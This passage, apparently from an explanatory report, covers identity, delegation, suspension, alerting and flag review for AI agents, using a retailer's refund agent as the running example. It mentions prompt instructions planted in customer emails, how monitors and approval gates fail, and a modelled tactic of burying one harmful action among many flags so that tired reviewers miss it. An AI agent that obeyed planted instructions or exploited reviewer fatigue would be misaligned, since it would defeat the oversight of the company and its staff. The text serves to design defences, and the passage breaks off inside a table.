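The bank's entry is accurate, since payout did make the call. But if the amount is wrong, the bank's complaint goes to payout's owners, who may find nothing wrong with their agent. They then have to search its records for the task number, which may not be there.

The chain can also break when work is delayed or a request leaves the company. Brandt may submit a batch at 17:00 that the agent processes at midnight, after his token has expired. If refund-eu then gets a new token in its own name, the record no longer shows Brandt. The retailer could instead store his instruction under the task number and let the login server issue new tokens based on it until a set time. When a request goes to an outside payment provider, the provider may not trust the retailer's login server or keep the fields in its tokens.

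Sub-agents can also share their parent's credential. He et al. acknowledge this limitation in the nationwide identity system for agents they describe, which China has built. A sub-agent in that system can sign actions with its parent's key pair, so an investigator can trace an action to the parent and its sub-agents but cannot tell which of them took it. For the retailer, separate identities for refund-eu and payout are worth the trouble because the two have different owners.

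Even with an unbroken chain, a system deciding whether to allow a request under RFC 8693 should consider only the subject and the current actor. The earlier actors are listed only for information. The card system therefore shouldn't rely on refund-eu's nested name to apply its 200-euro limit, and the login server has to copy that limit into each new token. The history is also only as reliable as the server that wrote it, since the earlier agents don't sign their own entries.

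The most effective repair is to take away payout's permanent key. If the agent can pay only with a token it got by exchanging someone else's, it can't make a payment without keeping the history. If the bank accepts only a permanent key, the retailer can put a small program between payout and the bank that holds the key, requires a proper token from payout and writes the log entry. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development for carrying this kind of context through a series of people and agents.

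### A working example from GitHub

GitHub already records who assigned a task to its Copilot coding agent. The agent works in the background on tasks from developers and saves its changes as commits, the recorded steps in a program's history. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, each commit lists Copilot as the author and the human who set the task as co-author. The commit message also links to the log of the session in which the agent made the change.

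Someone who finds a faulty line months later can therefore see that an agent wrote it, who asked for it, and what the agent did while writing it. The commit contains these details, so they stay with the code when someone copies the project. The retailer could do the same by putting the task number in the payment reference, which would appear on the customer's bank statement.

The co-author line in a Copilot commit names the person who requested the change, who may not have reviewed it, whereas the Linux kernel's "Signed-off-by" line shows that a human did. GitHub handles approval separately, with a rule on who may approve the agent's work. The commit also has no field for the agent's owner. If Copilot makes the same mistake in forty projects at a company, the commits identify forty requesters, but not the person who decided that the company should use the agent or how to configure it.

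### Stronger proof, and what it costs

The tokens described so far work inside one company, where everybody trusts the same login server. Researchers have proposed ways to extend them outside the company, and the proposals differ in what they prove.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers for AI systems and criteria for making them accessible and verifiable. What an identifier proves depends on who vouches for it. A name that an operator invents, as MJ Rathbun's operator presumably did, proves nothing about the operator.

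*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific design. According to *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the design extends OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect with a token for the agent, containing a unique identifier, a list of its capabilities and details of the delegation. A service that accepts the token has evidence that a known user gave a particular agent particular permissions. *Binding Agent ID* objects that the design depends on central identity providers, which create single points of failure and don't extend easily across organisations. This dependence matters on the open internet but not much at the retailer, which already relies on its login server for its employees.

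Lin and colleagues also object that, in almost every method so far, a key identifies its holder but not the code that is running, so a thief with an agent's key could run a different program under the agent's name. Their own system, BAID, addresses this by deriving the agent's identifier from its program, its configuration and its user's identifier. If someone alters the program, the identifier no longer matches.

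BAID relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one computer prove to another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. The first proof shows that a measurement of the operator's face matches a stored one. The second shows that the agent's configuration matches a fingerprint recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. Each later exchange with the AI model has its own proof, which also checks the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder a step unnoticed. BAID also proves that the model's answers came from the provider's server.

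The researchers tested a prototype on an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip. Proving the face match took 15 seconds, proving the configuration took 31 seconds, and proving each of three exchanges took 38 to 40 seconds. The total was about 163 seconds, although the calculations being proved took less than a tenth of a second. Checking is much faster, at 93 milliseconds for the last proof. The proofs grow by about 250 kilobytes per exchange, so if that growth continued, a task with 100 exchanges would end with a proof of about 25 megabytes.

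At the retailer, proving 200,000 calls a day at that speed would take about 90 such computers running around the clock. Faster hardware would reduce the number, but a customer would still wait while the agent proved each step. Registering and updating an agent also incur blockchain fees. Registration used about 508,000 units of gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation, and an update used about 129,000. Roth would need an update every time he changed the agent's configuration.

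The face check has two weaknesses. The proof establishes that two measurements match, not that a camera has just seen a living person, so someone who obtained the stored measurement might be able to submit it as both. A face also identifies whoever operates the agent, who may not be its owner. In the paper's example of an identifier, the user is a company's sales division, which a face check can't identify.

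BAID therefore makes most sense for a few valuable transactions between parties that don't trust each other. The retailer controls the machines its agents run on, so SPIFFE can give it most of the same benefit with a tiny fraction of the overhead.

### Authorisation is not intention

None of these methods can establish that Brandt wanted to refund 450 euros. His token shows that he was logged in, that he could request refunds and that refund-eu was acting for him. He may have asked for a 45-euro refund, or asked the agent to "sort out" the order without mentioning a refund.

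Even BAID wouldn't reveal an instruction that a customer had planted in an email. It would prove that the correct program had received the email, consulted the correct model and made the request. Its face check stops a stranger from operating the agent directly, but doesn't protect against text that a stranger sends the agent as part of a normal task.

It is better to ask Brandt to confirm only unusual refunds, and to show him the order, the amount and the reason, than to ask him to confirm every action. NIST warns that people who receive too many confirmation requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, and their approval is then no longer good evidence of what they intended.

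The log can preserve some evidence of intention if it records Brandt's original words separately from the agent's interpretation. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly distinguish human intent from what the agent carried out. An investigator can then see whether Brandt typed "refund 450" or the agent turned "refund 45" into 450. If the log contains only the agent's summary of the task, it may repeat the mistake the investigator is looking for.

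### How openly to name the owner

The retailer can decide how much to disclose about the owner, and to whom. This design does not require the owner's name to be visible to everyone who handles a token or reads a log.

Showing the owner's name openly is the fastest way to let someone with a complaint find them. This suits GitHub, where developers mostly work under names their colleagues can already see. It is less suitable for the retailer's dealings with its bank, which doesn't need to know that Vogel manages returns. If her name appeared on messages to customers, angry customers could find out where she lives.

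A pseudonym that the organisation can trace to a person avoids this. The bank sees owner 0417 and a shared contact address, and the retailer's staff can look up the name within seconds. OpenAI's safety identifiers similarly let developers label their users without naming them. A traceable pseudonym and shared address would have given Shambaugh a way to reach MJ Rathbun's operator, and someone able to act if the operator ignored him. But outsiders must trust the organisation to look up the number honestly, even when the answer embarrasses it.

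China's national system hides the owner's name from the organisations that deal with the agent and splits the information needed to find it between two government bodies, a design that He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding. A person proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service then gives a reference number instead of the name to the State Information Center, a government institute that runs the agent registry. The ministry can connect the number to the person but doesn't know about the agent, while the center can connect it to the agent but doesn't know who the person is. A business that deals with the agent learns only that its owner is a verified person or organisation.

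To trace an agent, a legal authority must first compel the State Information Center to release the reference number and then compel the ministry to identify the person. Only that authority sees both pieces of information. He and colleagues acknowledge that the pieces are kept apart by organisational rules rather than a mathematical barrier, so a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone. They argue that splitting the information at least leaves a record in two places. All of a person's agents also share one reference number, so the State Information Center can link them into a profile of that person without knowing the person's name.

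Three of the paper's four authors work for state bodies that take part in the system. They wrote before its launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so they report no measurements of how often authorities trace agents or how long it takes. They also admit that the person behind the reference number may be a front for someone else. Using the system was voluntary when they wrote, though a service may refuse agents without the credential.

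Requiring a legal process before identifying a flagged agent's owner would be far too slow for the retailer's own owners, because someone has to reach Roth while the agent is still running. Withholding names may be more useful for requesters, since a log of everything Brandt asks an agent to do is also a detailed record of his working day. The security team could keep the log with a number in place of his name, while the personnel department keeps the list matching numbers to names. An investigator would need both the log and the list, and Brandt's line manager couldn't browse the log to see how quickly he works.

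### What NIST and an international group recommend

NIST began its project on agent identity in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked which details an agent's identity must include, whether they should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue and withdraw agents' keys. They also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to connect that action to a human's authorisation, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The project covers agents inside organisations and leaves external agents from untrusted sources, such as MJ Rathbun, for possible later work.

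*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a published summary of them. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) NIST's August post also draws on the responses. It warns against the practices described above and against giving agents overly broad access, and stresses that most of these problems are decades old.

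In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as treating each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. In this summary, each agent also has minimal, temporary access and a log it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. A practice guide with tested examples is to follow.

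A similar effort, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, grew out of a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Under one of its ten principles for managing agents, traceable identity, each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent can't pass on. The identifier should let others check whom they are dealing with, let investigators attribute an action afterwards, and help someone intervene when the agent malfunctions.

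The Singapore principle also assigns responsibilities. Model developers should announce significant changes to a model so that organisations using it can recheck their agents' identities. That would help when a model is replaced overnight, which a SPIFFE certificate doesn't reveal. Cloud providers should tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs. Organisations that use agents should decide what happens to a credential when an agent keeps running after the session in which a person authorised it. Brandt's midnight batch is a small example of this.

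Both efforts focus on the person an agent acts for. The February paper discusses linking agents to "specific user identities", and Biometric Update's summary of the October principles refers to whoever launched the agent. At the retailer, that could be Brandt or the engineer who registered refund-eu and hasn't worked on it since. A company could follow this advice fully and still have no record of Vogel or Roth, so it has to add the owner number itself.

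## Stopping the right agent and telling the right person

At 14:02:31 the guardrail blocks the 450-euro refund and writes a log entry that can be traced to Roth and Vogel. No money has left the retailer, but refund-eu is still running and neither owner knows about the flag. The retailer needs rules, written in advance, for how much to stop before anyone knows what went wrong. It also has to get someone who can find the cause to start investigating.

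### How much to switch off

Suppose the retailer suspends a flagged agent for two hours and the flag turns out to be a false alarm. If each of the 400 agents has its own credential, the retailer loses 2 agent-hours. If all 400 share one key, the retailer can stop the agent only by withdrawing the key, which stops all of them, a loss of 800 agent-hours. For agents of average activity that run around the clock, that is about 42 missed tool calls with separate credentials and 16,700 with a shared key.

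The gap matters more if the retailer reacts to every flag this way. At 200 flags a day, a flag arrives about every seven minutes. With a shared key, the agents would run for about seven minutes between two-hour stops, so they would be off about 94% of the time. With separate credentials, each agent would receive a flag every two days or so and be off about 4% of the time. A company with a shared key would probably give up on suspensions and then have no practical way to stop an agent that is doing real harm.

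Even 4% is a lot to lose when the guardrail has already blocked the payment. The retailer can use the copy and task numbers in the log to stop only the copy or task involved, instead of the whole agent.

| What the retailer stops | What keeps running | When this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The task, so the agent may try again | A single refund over the limit |
| Task 5521 | Copy 17's other tasks | The agent retries, or splits 450 euros into three payments of 150 |
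| Copy 17 | The other nineteen copies | Only this copy misbehaves |
| All of refund-eu | The other 399 agents | Several copies make the same mistake, or wrong refunds have gone out |

A suspension also takes time to work. The token for order 88213 remains valid until 14:07 unless the payment system checks a list of withdrawn tokens. The retailer has to separately cancel transfers that refund-eu already passed to payout, because payout can still complete them with its permanent bank key.

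People who can repair the agent should keep their access. An anonymous Hacker News post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, describes a suspension in which a company's employees and administrators lost their Claude accounts while the API keys its software used kept working. The administrators could not view the API account they were still paying for. Nobody has verified the story, but the retailer could easily make the same mistake by disabling Roth's login because refund-eu is registered to him.

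### When the model provider suspends the company

Separate credentials limit the reach of a suspension only when the retailer imposes it. If all 400 agents reach their AI model through one account, the model's provider can still stop them all by suspending that account. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentinian fintech company, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Employees lost access to workflows and data. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Belo was told to appeal through a Google Form, and that once the accounts were restored, the only apparent explanation was a false positive.

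OpenAI's customers can narrow such a suspension by attaching an optional label, called a safety identifier, to each request to show which of their end users is behind it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing a username or email address, which produces a code that doesn't reveal the person's name. What happens after repeated flags depends on whether the company sends identifiers and which of two sets of rules applies. Under its general checks, introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI currently restricts identifiers for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out separate rules for models with strong hacking abilities.

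| | General checks | Cybersecurity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Without identifiers | The organisation gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, it loses access to the model | The whole organisation may temporarily lose access |
| With identifiers | OpenAI may delay one user's responses while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that user's identifier | One user may temporarily lose access, after warnings and human review |
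| Getting access back | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier | The limit runs for seven days, and support can be asked to lift it sooner |

The general checks allow seven days to fix the problem, so a warning email to an administrator on holiday could go unread for most of that time. Under the cybersecurity checks, the restriction itself lasts seven days.

Going by OpenAI's guidance, a mistaken block on an identifier under the general checks is therefore still permanent. That seems harsh for an automated judgment, even if OpenAI imposes such blocks only when it has high confidence. Identifiers don't fully protect the organisation either, because OpenAI may still cut off a company whose users repeatedly break its policies.

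A company can appeal against a warning, suspension or closure of its OpenAI account through the link in the notification email. It can also use a web form to appeal against warnings and permanent closures. OpenAI asks for the organisation's ID, the reasons the decision was wrong, the dates of any suspected unauthorised access, and the steps taken to secure the account, but it does not promise to restore access.

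### Identifiers for users and identifiers for agents

Safety identifiers identify end users, not the owners of agents. When Brandt asks refund-eu for a refund, he is the end user. If he misuses the agent, OpenAI can block him while the agent keeps working for everyone else. But if the agent is faulty, blocking users doesn't fix it. A single error in Roth's configuration might cause forty employees to lose access one after another, and no one at OpenAI would know to contact Roth.

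The retailer could send a label for refund-eu instead of one for Brandt, but OpenAI's guidance doesn't describe that use. A mistaken block might then stop the agent permanently. Giving the agent a new label could look like evasion, since OpenAI asks companies to prevent blocked users from returning under new accounts. The retailer should ask OpenAI before it labels the agent instead of Brandt.

A safety identifier also doesn't prove which agent acted, because any program that holds the company's API key can send any identifier. A thief could put Brandt's on every request. An agent's own credential is better evidence. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), administrators have been able since September to allow only keys that belong to service accounts and to set a maximum lifetime for new keys. These controls make separate keys somewhat easier to manage, but the first doesn't affect existing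 keys, so a retailer with an old shared key still has to replace it.

The retailer can still attach a stable label to every request and restrict only the label that caused the trouble. It has to apply the labels consistently, because OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over between its APIs or between sessions, and a single part of an agent that omits the label leaves a gap. The order of responses is also worth copying, since a short delay for extra checks is much less disruptive than a block.

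### Stopping one conversation

OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned agents, introduced in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, is closer to what the retailer needs. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread its instructions, for example when it moves sensitive data or deletes something. The system can stop a single conversation without interrupting the customer's other work. OpenAI states that a flag means the actions need review and does not establish a violation.

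After a stop, OpenAI tells the customer's application to send no further actions for that conversation and not to retry automatically. The application should save the request numbers, tool calls and its own records, and show the error to the user or operator responsible for the task. That person checks whether the agent did what they wanted and reviews any changes it already made.

The last check is necessary because the monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor reports a concern. OpenAI's alert includes a field for whether OpenAI paused the request, but "true" in that field confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, not that the agent stopped. Coverage also depends on how the developer built the agent. Some requests can trigger an alert but no automatic stop, and requests through the older Chat Completions API get neither.

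In ChatGPT, a user can sometimes read the findings and let a paused agent continue. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* from OpenAI advises leaving the task stopped if the user can't tell whether it is safe to continue. An API conversation cannot resume, so the retailer would have to start task 5521 again from its own records, taking care not to pay a refund twice.

### Why a name was not enough at Facebook

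Once the retailer has limited the damage, it has to tell someone. Sending each flag to a named owner may not be enough. Facebook tried something very similar with reports of programming errors, and almost nobody responded.

Facebook's Infer looks for errors in source code without running it. Its developers first ran it once a night on all the code for Facebook's Android app, read the results, and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers they thought best able to resolve them. The programmers acted on almost none of the reports, even though Infer's developers had worked hard to get the false positive rate down to what they believed was below 20%.

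The Infer team then ran the same analysis each time a programmer submitted a change for review. Infer posted its findings as comments on the change, aiming to do so in 15 to 20 minutes on average. Programmers now fixed more than 70% of the issues, although the false-positive rate was the same as before.

Facebook's programmers gave two reasons for the difference. First, a report about last month's code interrupts today's work, and the programmer has to remember how the old code worked before fixing it. A comment during review arrives while they are already thinking about the change. Second, a review comment is more likely to be relevant to the person who receives it. With the nightly reports, the person who caused an error might have left the company, and someone who knew the code might not be working on it.

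Reports were not randomly assigned to the two methods, and the first attempt covered only a few dozen issues. Timing and relevance changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. By default, the review comments also covered only errors that the change had introduced, and a colleague reviewing the change could see whether its author had dealt with them. All of the reports concerned code, whereas an agent's flag may come from an odd email at three in the morning. Still, the rise from almost nothing to 70% is large enough to be good evidence that putting a name on a report does not by itself get people to act.

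Meta's later success with naming one reviewer fits this account reasonably well, because the reviewer received the request while a colleague was waiting for an answer.

The retailer should therefore send Roth each flag within a minute or two, in the tool where he already works, rather than in a nightly list like Facebook's first attempt. The notice should include a reason to think the flag concerns him. If he changed refund-eu's configuration at 13:40 and the flags began at 14:02, for example, it should mention the change. If another developer made the change, she should get a copy, but Roth should still be responsible for making sure that someone replies.

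### Reaching the right person the first time

Facebook also measured the time spent when a report goes to the wrong person. *Fix Fast* describes the company's project, begun in 2019, to reduce the time engineers spent on faults. For tasks that had three or more owners before being resolved, close to 50% of the total time went on passing the task around. One remedy was a button labelled "I'm not the right owner". Previously, engineers who received someone else's task had to work out who should have it. When they pressed the button, software picked the next most likely person and used their answer to improve its later choices.

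The retailer's job is easier because it can look up the owner in a register instead of guessing. It should still offer the "not mine" button, since registers go out of date. When Roth presses it, the retailer should send the notice to the second developer, Lena Hoffmann, and tell the person who keeps the register that the entry may be wrong. The flag should stay open until somebody accepts it, so that nobody can dismiss it by pressing "not mine".

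The other difficulty is the volume of reports. A Facebook engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and important reports got lost among trivial ones. If a misplaced decimal point causes 60 of the retailer's 200 flags on a Tuesday, Roth needs one notice with a count of 60. The retailer can group flags that share an agent, a rule and an apparent cause, and send a new notice only when the problem gets worse or changes.

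Alerts from a model provider need an extra step, because the provider doesn't know who Roth is. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, a misalignment alert contains a broad category such as unintended data transfer, the model, the time, the request and response numbers, and whether OpenAI registered a pause, but it has no field for an owner. The retailer has to match the request number to task 5521, the task to refund-eu, and refund-eu to owner 0417. This takes a second if the agent saved OpenAI's request number with the task, but otherwise it may be impossible.

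OpenAI sends these alerts to a web address that the customer sets for each API project. Giving each team its own project would narrow the search even when a number is missing. For products that use safety identifiers, OpenAI's *Webhook Events* lists similar automatic messages for warnings and deactivations. The retailer should connect both to the same system so they don't depend on one administrator's inbox.

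### What the notice should contain

A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum shows what can happen when a notice lacks detail. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer called sergeykomlev describes building a tool to export customer accounts from the company's own system and receiving a cyber-abuse warning about a day later. By this account, neither the warning nor the reply to an appeal identified the request or the policy involved, so the developer didn't know what to change. The account is one-sided and unverified, but it ends with a modest request for notices to identify the conversation and the rule, and to explain the behaviour briefly.

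OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* lists much the same details for customers to include when they report a mistaken block: the exact message, the model, the date, time and time zone, the request number and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. An organisation can reasonably expect its own guardrails to give its staff at least as much information.

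A notice about the coffee machine might look like this:

```
refund-eu may have broken a rule          Severity: medium

To:          Daniel Roth (copy: Ines Vogel)
Attempted:   refund of 450 EUR, order 88213, 14:02:31 CET
Rule:        refunds over 200 EUR need a supervisor's approval
Result:      payment blocked, no money sent
Stopped:     task 5521; all 20 copies still running
Agent:       refund-eu, copy 17, owner 0417
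Requester:   j.brandt
Related:     3 similar flags since 13:40, when D. Roth
             changed the agent's configuration
Evidence:    search the logs for task 5521
Rule owner:  payment controls team
Accept by:   14:33, then Lena Hoffmann is called
Reply:       [I'm on it]  [Not mine]  [Call security]
```

Roth can see from the lines on the result and on what has stopped whether he has to act in the next minute or can finish what he is doing. The rule's owner is listed in case the rule is at fault, as it would be if a supervisor had approved the refund.

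The notice leaves out the customer's name and email and the text of any message the agent read, because notices end up on phones and in chat channels where too many people can read them. Copying the message text could also pass any planted instructions in it to other agents that read the channel. Roth can see the omitted details in the logs if he has permission.

### Who hears first, and how soon

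The retailer can set the order by how much harm is possible and whether a crime or a data leak might be involved. For refund-eu, the rules might be:

| Severity | Example | Automatic stop | First person told | Deputy called after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One blocked refund | The call | Roth, in his work queue | One working day |
| Medium | Several blocked refunds with the same apparent fault | The affected tasks | Roth, by direct message | 30 minutes |
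| High | Wrong refunds have gone out | All of refund-eu | Roth, by phone, with a message to Vogel | 15 minutes |
| Security | A stolen credential, planted instructions, leaked personal data or suspected misuse | All of refund-eu and any credential involved | The security officer on duty, by phone | 5 minutes |

Facebook divided its reports in a similar way. Infer's findings went to the programmer. Zoncolan, a companion tool that looks for security faults, sent its findings to the security engineer on duty, who could then comment on the programmer's change. A specialist is more likely than Roth to recognise an attack, and Roth might restart an agent that an attacker still controls. In most security cases the officer should still call Roth within minutes, since he knows the agent best. If a customer planted instructions in an email, Roth isn't a suspect, so the officer has no reason to delay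 the call.

The deadlines in the table are judgments, and no one has tested them on agents. A company can calculate its own deadlines from how much it is willing to lose. Suppose refund-eu pays 100 refunds a day, evenly spread, and a fault turns each 19-euro refund into 190 euros. These refunds pass the guardrail because they are below the 200-euro limit. A later comparison with the order prices reveals the error. The retailer is losing about 710 euros an hour. If it is willing to lose 200 euros before calling a second person, it has about 17 minutes, which the table rounds down to 15.

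The deadline should stay short even after a suspension, because the suspension may have failed, as OpenAI's warning about its own pause field suggests, and payout may still be sending transfers. The retailer should assume that the harm is continuing until somebody has checked. Once the suspension is confirmed to have worked, delay mostly affects customers who are waiting for refunds, so the responder can take more time.

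The countdown should end only when Roth accepts the flag, because Roth may be asleep when the message arrives. Roth could also accept a flag without starting work on it, so for high-severity flags the retailer can ask for a first written finding within 30 minutes of acceptance and call Hoffmann if none arrives. The finding can be as brief as "suspension confirmed, cause unknown". If Roth and Hoffmann each have an 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes, the retailer has a 96% chance of reaching one of them within half an hour. This assumes that their absences are unrelated, so they shouldn't take the same week off.

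If neither answers, the next call goes to a manager on duty, who can send the refunds to staff for manual payment. The agent stays off in the meantime. OpenAI likewise advises that when an agent does sensitive security work and no reviewer is available, the application should refuse the action. Vogel can disable refund-eu if an automatic stop fails, but she can't repair it, so her reply shouldn't cancel the call to Hoffmann.

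### When the owner must not hear first

Roth should not be notified at first if someone may have stolen his account, because a message to it would warn the thief. Nor should he be notified at first if he may be misusing the agent himself, because early notice would give him time to delete evidence. The same applies to Vogel and anyone else who would normally get a copy.

The retailer should write down the signs in advance, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether a colleague looks suspicious. They would include a login to Roth's account from an unfamiliar device shortly before the flag, a change from his account that raised the refund limit or turned off logging, and refunds sent to an owner's bank account. Owning a flagged agent is no reason to suspect Roth.

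When one of these signs appears, the security officer can take the following steps:

1. Suspend refund-eu, and save its logs and configuration before anyone changes them. If money is still leaving, the suspension comes first.
2. End all of Roth's open sessions, and replace any keys that his account could read. OpenAI likewise advises customers to revoke and replace a compromised key promptly.
3. If theft seems likely, call Roth on the number in his personnel file. The thief may be reading his email and chat, and may have changed the number in his online profile.
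4. If misuse seems likely, let security and the personnel department decide together when to speak to him.
5. Ask Hoffmann for technical help, after checking that the same signs don't point to her.
6. Set a time, perhaps four hours later, to either tell Roth or record why he still can't know.

The last step protects an innocent owner. *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post by alabunskiy on OpenAI's forum, reports that a company lost its whole API account over activity it didn't recognise. The company suspected that someone had stolen a key, but the reply to its appeal didn't explain what OpenAI had found, so the company couldn't trace the misuse. This account is unverified too. If it is accurate, the people best placed to find a stolen key lacked the evidence they needed. Roth would be in the same position if the security team suspected him at 14:05 and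 forgot to call him once it had cleared him.

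## Deciding whether a flag is a violation or a false alarm

Roth has accepted the flag on the 450-euro refund, and someone now has to decide whether refund-eu broke a rule. That takes a few minutes with the order, the log and the list of approvals at hand. The number of other flags waiting makes the work difficult, because even an accurate guardrail can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

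### Why most flags are false alarms

So far, the retailer's guardrails have flagged 200 of its 200,000 daily calls. Of those 200,000 calls, 20 are violations. Suppose the retailer switches to stricter guardrails that catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 0.5% of other calls. Each day they would flag 18 violations and about 1,000 harmless calls, so under 2% of the flags would be actual violations.

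These guardrails judge 99.5% of harmless calls correctly, but harmless calls outnumber violations by about 10,000 to one, so most flags are false alarms. If 2,000 of the calls were violations instead of 20, nearly two thirds of the flags would be real. So if Roth and his colleagues improve their agents so that they commit fewer violations, a larger share of the flags will be false, even though the guardrails work as well as before.

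Reviewing the flags takes about 68 hours a day at four minutes each, so a central team would need eight or nine people who do nothing else. If the retailer instead sends each flag to the agent's owner and the flags are evenly spread, each of the 400 owners spends about ten minutes a day. Owners may also be quicker, since Roth knows what refund-eu normally does and a central reviewer would have to find out.

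The flags are unlikely to be spread evenly, however. Suppose five agents produce 80% of them. Each of the five then produces about 163 flags a day, which would take its owner nearly eleven hours to review, while the owners of the other 395 agents spend about two minutes each. An average agent makes only 500 calls a day, so about a third of its calls would be flagged. Either the agent is badly broken or the rule doesn't fit its work. The owner should find out which before judging more flags one by one.

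If the rule doesn't fit, the retailer can grant an exception, which is a recorded permission for a named agent to do something a guardrail would otherwise flag. Suppose exceptions, mostly for those five agents, cut the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.05%.

| Harmless calls flagged | Violations caught | False flags a day | True flags a day | Violations missed a day | Share of flags that are real | Review time a day |
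|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 1.8% | 68 hours |
| 0.05% | 90% | 100 | 18 | 2 | 15% | 8 hours |
| 0.05% | 80% | 100 | 16 | 4 | 14% | 8 hours |

If the exceptions silence only false alarms, one person can review the remaining flags in a working day. But the exceptions may also silence some real violations. If detection falls from 90% to 80%, the retailer misses four violations a day instead of two, or about 730 more a year.

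Whether the exceptions are worthwhile depends on how much a missed violation costs. They save about 60 hours of review a day. If an hour costs 40 euros, that is 2,400 euros, or 1,200 euros for each additional violation missed. The exceptions are worthwhile for mistaken refunds of 450 euros, but not for leaks of customers' addresses, so the retailer should do this calculation separately for each rule.

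### Reviewers get tired

The calculation optimistically assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

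If the retailer's reviewers did as badly as the testers, a tired one would recognise about one of the 18 violations among 1,000 false alarms, while fresh ones with a shorter list might recognise three of 16. The stricter guardrails would then flag more violations but lead to fewer findings. Real reviewers should do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and were approving commands in passing rather than investigating flags. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was replacing human approval with an automatic check as the default. But the decline over a session is plausible, and the retailer can limit it by not giving any reviewer a list of 163.

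Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the same problem. In one simulation, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. If the guardrail sends this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% if it sends only 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan didn't measure real people. The model does show how an attacker could exploit tired reviewers by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones that the guardrail is likely to flag.

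### Published error rates for guardrails

The retailer's assumed rates are close to some published ones. Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model to decide whether to allow the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 17% could easily be off by ten percentage points. At the retailer, these rates would produce about 800 false flags and 17 true ones a day.

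Auto mode reaches these rates in two stages. A fast filter first blocks 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of overreaching ones. The filter alone would give the retailer 17,000 false flags a day. The model then reasons more carefully about the flagged calls, which removes about 95% of the false alarms but raises the share of overreaching calls missed to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce false alarms, much as the retailer does with its exceptions.

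The same guardrail can do much worse on other work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of safe ones. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because employees' everyday requests are seldom that ambiguous. But the retailer can't assume that an error rate from a vendor's test applies to refunds.

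Error rates also depend on what information the guardrail has. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A guardrail that read the whole conversation but couldn't see what the command did blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The researchers then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the guardrail a short report of its effects. With the report, the guardrail blocked 1.0% of the safe twins and blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Of the dangerous tasks, 7.8% ended in harm, compared with 17.6% without the report. Having a model predict the effects did not reduce the false alarms.

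The retailer can give the guardrail the order's price and any supervisor's approval before it decides, though it can't run a bank transfer in a sealed copy and undo it afterwards. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much that information might help. It tested models on 1,215 access requests from public examples, each with the full policy and the permissions in force. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly refused ten of 767 permitted requests and wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden ones.

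| Guardrail | Tested on | Harmless or permitted cases blocked | Harmful or forbidden cases allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
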